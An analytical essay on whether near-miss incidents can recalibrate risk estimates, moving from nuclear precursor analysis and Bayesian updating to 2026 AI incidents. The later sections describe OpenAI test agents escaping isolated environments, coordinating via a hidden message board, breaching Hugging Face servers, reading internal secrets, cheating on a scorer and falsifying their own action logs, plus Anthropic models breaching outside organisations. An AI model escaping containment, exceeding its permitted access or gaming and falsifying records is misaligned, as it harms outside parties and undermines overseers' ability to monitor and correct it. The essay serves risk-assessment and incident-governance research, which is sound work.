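Even with no double counting, the sum of the CCDPs can't show whether the PRA model is right, because analysts use that model to calculate each CCDP.

Suppose the NRC's model puts a pump's chance of failing at 1% when the true chance is 10%. For every event in which the pump was the last defence, the CCDP is ten times too low, and so is the core damage frequency from the same model's accident sequences. The two estimates agree, but their agreement doesn't confirm either one. A missing accident route has the same effect, because both calculations omit it.

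The sum does test part of the model independently. If the model predicts 50 losses of outside power in a decade and 100 occur, the sum will reflect the 100. Experience corrects the frequencies of events and faults that happen often enough to count, but the probability of the further failures needed for an accident comes from the model alone.

The share of the accident sequence that has to be modelled varies between precursors. At Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, most of the sequence had already happened, and the model covered a last step with a probability of 30 to 40%. At Waterford, the modelled part had a probability of six in a million. About 65% of the latest decade's measured risk comes from calculations for two precursors in which the reactor still had most of its defences, both with conditional core damage probabilities below one in a thousand.

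The models are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that NRC's models did not capture 30% of the US precursors of 2000 to 2010. The programme deserves credit for finding these gaps, but the gaps suggest there are others that no event has yet exposed. According to NRC's 2024 description, most of its models still don't include fires or floods that start inside the plant, although a fire caused the event at the top of the table. Analysts assess those hazards separately with a rougher method, which may not produce a number.

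The models also change over time. NRC analysts have included earthquakes when scoring all plant faults since 2018, and high winds since 2020, so a fault today can get a higher score than the same fault would have received in 2015. Better models could therefore account for part of a rise in the total, or hide part of a real fall in risk.

*Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) goes further and argues that core damage frequencies from PRAs are biased towards optimism, mainly because the calculation can't account for links between the event that starts an accident and the defences against it. A flood, for example, may cut off outside power and disable the backup generators. The paper also argues that in practice there can be no direct data on how prone a reactor is to core damage. If so, precursors can't supply such data either, because their CCDPs come from the same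 kind of calculation.

### Treating a near miss as evidence

In 1990, the risk analyst Stan Kaplan argued for a Bayesian treatment of near misses, in which an analyst starts with a range of plausible values for a quantity and revises it as evidence comes in. The analyst treats a near miss as evidence about each step of the accident sequence that it tested, rather than counting it as a fraction of an accident.

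Suppose that a plant's risk model has a sequence of three steps. Outside power fails, then the generator fails, then the pump fails. The analyst's starting estimates are worth two power failures in 40 years, one generator failure in 50 starts and one pump failure in 100 uses, so the frequency of core damage is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10 per million years.

Over the next ten years, the power fails once and the generator fails once in ten starts, including tests. The estimates become three power failures in 50 years and two generator failures in 60 starts. If the pump was not used in that time, its estimate stays at 0.01, and the frequency is now 0.06 × 0.033 × 0.01, or about 20 per million years, twice the old figure. If the generator had started all ten times, its estimate would have fallen to one failure in 60 starts, and the frequency would have stayed at about 10 per million years.

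Successes count as well as failures. If the pump had worked in the near miss, an analyst with records of only ten earlier uses, one of them a failure, would lower its estimated failure rate from 10% to about 9%. When the main uncertainty is about the last defence, a near miss in which that defence works can reduce the estimated risk of an accident.

Johnson and Rasmuson's method also uses both failures and successes to estimate annual core damage frequencies. They propose a way to calculate, given everything known, how likely it was that at least one core damage accident would happen over a past period. If the true frequency were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, that probability over 1,000 reactor-years would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

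Bayesian updating avoids the double counting, since each observation changes one estimate once. It can also use one component's failure to update the estimates for others. If one generator fails because of a bad batch of parts, a method that allows for dependence will raise the estimate for the other generators. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* addresses this problem. Some circularity remains, because the analyst still has to decide which steps the sequence has. In the example, the ten years provided no evidence about the third step, so its estimate kept its starting value, and a route that nobody had drawn would still be missing.

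### Checking against accidents

Actual accidents provide a check on PRA estimates that needs no plant model. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years at commercial plants worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. This gives a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a plausible range of 1 to 10. Modern PRAs often give about one per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies an average of 0.15 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Even if the three Fukushima reactors count as one accident, the chance of three or more accidents at that rate is about one in 2,000.

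After Fukushima, critics of the NRC emphasized this gap and complained that PRAs had not predicted the accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought the first complaint oversimplified the statistics and the second misunderstood PRA. The worldwide figure mixes old and new reactors of very different designs, so it can't refute an estimate for a particular American plant today. But it is good evidence that one in 100,000 is too low as an average for the whole history of the industry.

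Wheatley and colleagues used US precursors to track how the frequency changed over time. They found a high rate before Three Mile Island and a roughly 100-fold fall afterwards, which they attribute to the repairs and lessons that followed the accident. Their recent figures support PRA estimates for US plants of below one in 10,000, and perhaps as low as one in 100,000. The fall is fairly convincing because it reflects many fewer dangerous events. The match with today's PRAs is weaker evidence because the CCDPs also came from PRA models. Wheatley and colleagues caution that the method assumes precursor analysis is complete and representative, and that it may not fully capture very rare accidents more severe than those a plant was designed to withstand.

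For other countries, the team converted scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale into rough CCDPs. The result for Western Europe and Canada since Three Mile Island was about one in 10,000, similar to the United States, while Eastern Europe's was about five in 10,000, even excluding Chernobyl. The scores are very coarse, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

The same group at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, went on to build a database of nuclear events and in 2021 published a statistical analysis of 1,250 of them. Pooling events from many countries helps because serious precursors are rare. The companion work, *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021), concerns simplified models that analysts could apply to events at many plants. Wheatley and colleagues had proposed these because national programmes use different methods, which makes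 their results hard to compare. A common model would make a CCDP from France comparable with one from Japan, but any route to core damage that it omitted would be missing from all 1,250 calculations.

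## Whether AI incidents can recalibrate AI risk estimates

A nuclear analyst can estimate the probability that a near miss would have led to core damage because the NRC already has a model of the plant, which includes the probability of each further failure required. AI assessors have no model that complete. The closest AI equivalents to these near misses are several cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke into real computer systems without causing a disaster. OpenAI and outside investigators described one of these cases in detail.

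An incident is a precursor only in relation to a particular accident. Here the obvious accident is loss of control, in which an AI system does serious harm that nobody asked for and its operators can't stop it in time. In a rough four-step sequence, the system goes beyond its task, escapes the environment its developer confined it to, takes control of other computer systems, and uses that control to do lasting damage.

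### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a hard set of hacking exercises, with fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent had an isolated virtual computer and was supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

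METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, covers the days around the attack. The table divides the whole episode into three candidate precursors.

| Event | Steps completed | What stopped the rest | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs in May and June | Agents went beyond their tasks and reached the internet | Staff rebuilt the affected service after an outage on 4 July | Closed a known route and restarted the tests |
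| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Agents also took control of another company's servers | Many agents' runs ended on 12 July | Called loss of control a possibility with today's models, and began monitoring the written reasoning of its stronger models in all tests that use tools |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's research systems, 13 to 19 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security alert on 19 July, after which staff began stopping the tests | Told staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false |

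OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' activity declined as their runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

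The agents also had no evident reason to take the fourth step. OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was cheating by looking up solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. Neither aim required lasting damage. When an incident doesn't challenge a safety system, a nuclear analyst assumes the system's usual chance of failing. The equivalent here is the chance that someone would have stopped agents with the same access and a more harmful aim, but AI has no counterpart to a nuclear plant's risk model from which to estimate it.

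There were several warnings in the two months before the attack. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue, according to Axios. When security staff rebuilt the affected service in July, they wiped the agents' message board without understanding what it was for, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. A precursor programme would have recorded the May events as two completed steps, more than six weeks before agents completed the third.

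OpenAI called the July events a "warning shot". Its response included isolating the weights of the internal model that drove the attack and pausing some training. Its largest planned training run resumed on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These are substantial changes to its safeguards, but OpenAI published its change of view as a judgement in words, which would need further work before it could be used in a risk model.

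### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic. Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems before release, according to Axios.

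Like OpenAI's agents, the Anthropic models took control of outside systems in the four-step sequence. But errors in the set-up presumably gave them a way out that a properly isolated agent would have had to find for itself. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about how often agents escape and better evidence about what they do once they can reach a real target.

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its published misalignment rating in August, though neither the old rating nor the new one is numerical.

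### Updating the invented example

The invented attack shows how an assessor could quantify such a change. Each of its 100 attempts a year has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of passing the first two steps, so the risk model predicts ten network takeovers a year. One in ten of these ends in a payment, which gives one success a year. Suppose victims report 30 takeovers in one year.

The assessor was never certain of the figure of ten. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Gamma distribution, which has two settings, called shape and rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 0.2, the average is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 events a year, and there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between about 1 and 28. This starting estimate, or prior, carries the same weight as having seen two events in a fifth of a year. To update it, the assessor adds the new events to the shape and the time spent watching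 to the rate:

(2 + 30) ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 26.7 events a year.

If one in ten events still ends in a payment, there are about 2.7 successes a year, well above the 1.5 at which the developer promised to reconsider public access. The plausible range for the number of events is now about 18 to 37 a year, much narrower than before.

The result depends partly on how firmly the assessor held the first estimate. A prior with the same average but a shape of 20 and a rate of 2 counts as much as two years of observation. Updating it gives (20 + 30) ÷ (2 + 1) = 16.7 events and 1.7 successes. Assessors should therefore settle the prior before they see the count, because otherwise they could choose one that keeps the total under the limit.

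The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same all year and that the assessor knows how much activity produced the 30 events, hears about every event, and knows the chance that an event becomes a success.

### How much activity produced the events

Thirty events in a year could come from 100 attempts, which would mean that the chance of passing the first two steps had tripled to 0.3, or from 300 attempts, which would mean that attackers had become more active but no more skilful. In the first case the developer should look at what its system can do, and in the second at its price and who can use it.

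The Hugging Face case has unusually good data on exposure. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them took part on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. But "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, so the share that took part on the board is somewhere between 1% and 6%. The 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July. Dividing 700 by 1,200 could therefore understate the share that joined when they had the chance, because some of the other 500 may have finished before the attack began.

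Even an exact count of all agents might be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The risk apparently depended on how many agents faced a task they couldn't solve and had the budget to keep trying. Dividing the number of incidents by all agents would therefore underestimate the risk of a test made up of such tasks.

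In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model. Sol may be much less inclined to behave this way, or OpenAI may have run fewer Sol agents. Telling which would require the number of agents for each model.

A rate measured in testing may also not hold in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. A risk model of the public product that used the July rate could therefore overestimate this tendency by a factor of 100. But customers run far more agents than testers do. If they ran a hundred times as many on comparable tasks, a rate 100 times lower would produce as many events as in testing.

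Events can also come in clusters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. If 25 of the 30 events in the invented example came from a single campaign, the assessor might count six independent events. The estimate would then be (2 + 6) ÷ 1.2 = 6.7 a year, which is lower than the estimate before any events were seen. The 700 agents at Hugging Face shared one message board and copied each other's methods, so counting them as 700 separate events would clearly be wrong. But counting them as one event would treat the group like a single agent, and METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached on its own.

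### Events that nobody reports

If victims report only half of all events, a year of watching is worth half a year. The update becomes

(2 + 30) ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 45.7 events a year,

or about 4.6 successes. If they report a quarter, it is 71 events and 7.1 successes. The same 30 reports therefore support anything from 2.7 to 7.1 successes, depending on a share that nobody observes directly.

A change in reporting can also look like a change in risk. Suppose attackers cause 60 events every year and victims report half of them. If a new law raises the reported share to 90%, the number of reports goes from 30 to 54, and an assessor who overlooks the law will infer that risk rose by 80%.

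Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the same worry. They pointed to selection effects in the historical data, such as developers publicising their successes and leaving out failures. Sources also differ widely on how much damage an incident did, which makes it hard to test a risk model against past incidents even where records exist.

Assessors can sometimes estimate the share of incidents they have missed by comparing two sources. If automatic monitors detect 20 events, people report 15, and ten appear on both lists, then the monitors caught two thirds of the events that people noticed. If they catch the same share of all events, the true total is about 30, compared with the 25 distinct events on the lists. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, so the comparison is possible at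 least for ordinary faults. The method fails if some events are hard for both people and monitors to notice, because neither list will include them.

Agents that hide their actions would cause that kind of gap. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. It argues that training a model to pass tests for bad behaviour may also teach it to conceal that behaviour, which turns evident failures into hidden ones. A falling count of incidents would then look like progress even if the bad behaviour continued.

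The July evidence gives this some support. Agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small and easy to spot. They seem to have been aimed at the scorer, and according to Greenblatt the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, a log that the agents under study can edit is a poor basis for counting near misses.

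The investigators also faced limits. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, the data missed a small part of the activity, and METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it says that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. This was the best-documented incident of the year, so the evidence on ordinary incidents probably has larger gaps.

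### What incident databases can supply

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from press reports and volunteer submissions, but they count different things. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and "near harm", while the OECD's monitor requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database also runs a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. This helps coverage, but it means that the count partly reflects how keen the volunteers are.

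Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries. Eight of the nine had reporting systems that went beyond independent databases. They call independent AI incident databases a good first step but find that these lack industry and government support and often lack the detail needed to learn from an event.

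Classifying incidents adds more noise. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by severity, cause and type of risk. To check this method, MIT had two experts rate the same ten incidents. On severity, they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement (MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026)). The best language model matched the experts' level of agreement, but that level was low. MIT also adjusted the model's instructions on the same ten incidents, so the match may not hold on new ones.

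If one reader of the same files counts 30 events that passed the second step and another counts 20, their updated estimates are 2.7 and 1.8 successes a year. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which should improve the labels but could also create or erase apparent trends. Anyone using the tracker in a risk model would need to record the version of the labels used.

AI incident databases are more useful for finding scenarios missing from a risk model than for estimating rates. One credible report of an unfamiliar kind of attack can show that the attack is possible, even if nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

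### What the law requires developers to report

Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. Most of these laws were written for accountability after harm and are poorly suited to near misses.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
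| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The definitions come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the New York date from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version of the New York law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

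On these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable. Nobody was killed or injured, and it is doubtful that copied code and exposed credentials amount to serious harm to property. The closest fit is California's clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A regulator could argue that the clause applied, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception and the agents tampered with records. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

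The EU's Code of Practice is wider in one respect, since it counts a near miss as grounds for updating a Model Report. A signatory may therefore have to revise its own assessment because of an event it does not have to report as a serious incident, and other developers could keep using the assumption that the event disproved.

Lawmakers could require reports of near misses, but developers may hide any they fear being punished for. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity and some legal protection. Participants in a workshop run by Jackson and colleagues suggested a similar neutral body for AI, with protection for developers who disclose a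 danger in good faith. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the company published its technical report, according to Axios. The subpoena may be entirely justified, but protection might matter because cases like this could make other developers less willing to disclose dangers.

### Evidence about last month's model

Even if exposure were known exactly and every event were reported, there would be too few events to reliably estimate any one model's risk. With 30 events a year and a new release every five weeks, each model would generate about three events before the next one replaced it.

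Pooling data across releases gives assessors more events to work with but can hide a sudden change. Suppose a new release causes six events in its first five weeks, a pace of 62 a year. An assessor who adds them to last year's data gets (32 + 6) ÷ (1.2 + 0.1) ≈ 29 events a year, hardly more than the earlier 27. Discarding the old data isn't clearly right either, because if the true rate were still 27 a year, five weeks would bring six or more events about one time in twenty.

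Sceptics doubt that AI can copy the nuclear programme mainly because AI systems change so quickly. A reactor's pumps change little in a decade, so a failure in 2016 is still informative about the risk in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face mostly involved an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent inquiry into an incident could take weeks or months. By then, the developer may have a new model and different safeguards.

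Sceptics are right about estimates that depend on the AI model's abilities, but estimates that depend on people and procedures go out of date more slowly. These include how long staff take to respond to an alert, how often someone sets up a test wrongly, and how quickly an outside company revokes exposed credentials. Incidents from several generations of models can inform these estimates, provided that the developer hasn't changed the procedure. OpenAI changed its procedures after July, so its slow response that month is already poor evidence of how it would respond now.

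### The step that nobody has tested

The assessor estimated successful attacks per year by multiplying the 27 annual near misses by 0.1, the original estimate of the probability of extracting a payment. The count of near misses provides no evidence about that probability unless some of the attackers tried to extract a payment.

Suppose the attackers asked for money in all 30 cases and were never paid. If the true chance of payment were one in ten, that would happen only about 4% of the time. If the assessor's original estimate rested on ten past cases, one of which ended in a payment, the record would now be one payment in 40 cases, or 0.025. Multiplying that rate by 26.7 events a year gives 0.7 successes a year, less than before the near misses. If defenders had instead cut the attackers off before they asked for money, the estimate would stay at 2.7. So the assessor needs to know how each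 event ended as well as how many there were.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average size of the harm. Under certain assumptions, the second probability equals the chance that the system carries out a faulty action before anyone stops it. A developer can measure what drives that chance, such as how quickly staff notice a fault and how quickly they can shut the system down.

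Their example also shows that a single event is weak evidence about a rate. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure leads to harm, and infer a 98% probability that the software release would fail. But this treats the actual loss as the expected loss. A firm with a 1% chance of such a failure could have lost the same amount.

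OpenAI says its last defence, the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is some evidence that the defence works, but during the investigation OpenAI also improved its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the system it tested includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had already shaped it, and its chance of catching a different kind of attack could be much lower.

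The sceptics' deeper objection is that nobody can check the final step against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in these risk models haven't happened and that few near misses are well documented. Validating a risk model would require the outcomes it is meant to prevent. They suggest checking parts of the model instead, for instance by comparing the estimate for one scenario with the result of a controlled trial. This wouldn't validate the whole sequence, but it avoids the circularity of the nuclear precursor sum because the trial's result doesn't come from the risk model.

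### When one event is enough

An assessor doesn't need a rate to find out that an assumption is wrong. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its isolated test environments are very secure, with an escape once in a million runs. It gives a 5% chance to the possibility that agents escape once in a thousand runs. Then an agent escapes during the first thousand runs. This had a 0.1% chance of happening if the environments were secure and a 63% chance if they weren't:

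(0.05 × 0.63) ÷ (0.05 × 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97.

One event has raised the developer's confidence that its environments are weak from 5% to 97%. The developer still can't say whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in three hundred, but it has good reason to stop relying on isolation. It also needs only a rough count of runs, since the conclusion would be much the same with 500 or 2,000.

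In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a reporting duty based on this idea. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, so near misses would need no separate definition. The developer would have to report each incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The proposal covers systems on public release, so it would not have applied to the July attack, though Ortega notes that developers could write such arguments for internal use as well.

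The 2026 incidents overturned at least two assumptions that a developer might reasonably have held. One is that agents running in separate environments act independently, which would let an assessor estimate the risk from one agent and multiply by the number of agents. The other is that risk to outsiders begins when a product launches. A risk model that starts with a criminal opening an account does not cover harm from a developer's own test, so accounting for these incidents requires adding a scenario, not just raising an estimate.

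After that, the developer can measure a rate by testing instead of waiting for more accidents, as OpenAI did when it tested whether models go beyond their permitted target. In such a test, the developer knows the number of trials, records every failure and keeps the system fixed, which is rarely possible with accidents. But a result of zero, like Astra's, doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 trials with no failures, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible, or 600 of 20,000 agents.

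Sceptics can fairly reply that an incident can't overturn an assumption until the developer hears about it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, which was enough to disprove the assumption that isolated agents work alone. But the people who led the response in July didn't know what the board was or why it mattered. An assumption register would have helped only if the team in May had known which entry its observation contradicted and had been required to report it to someone who could stop the tests.
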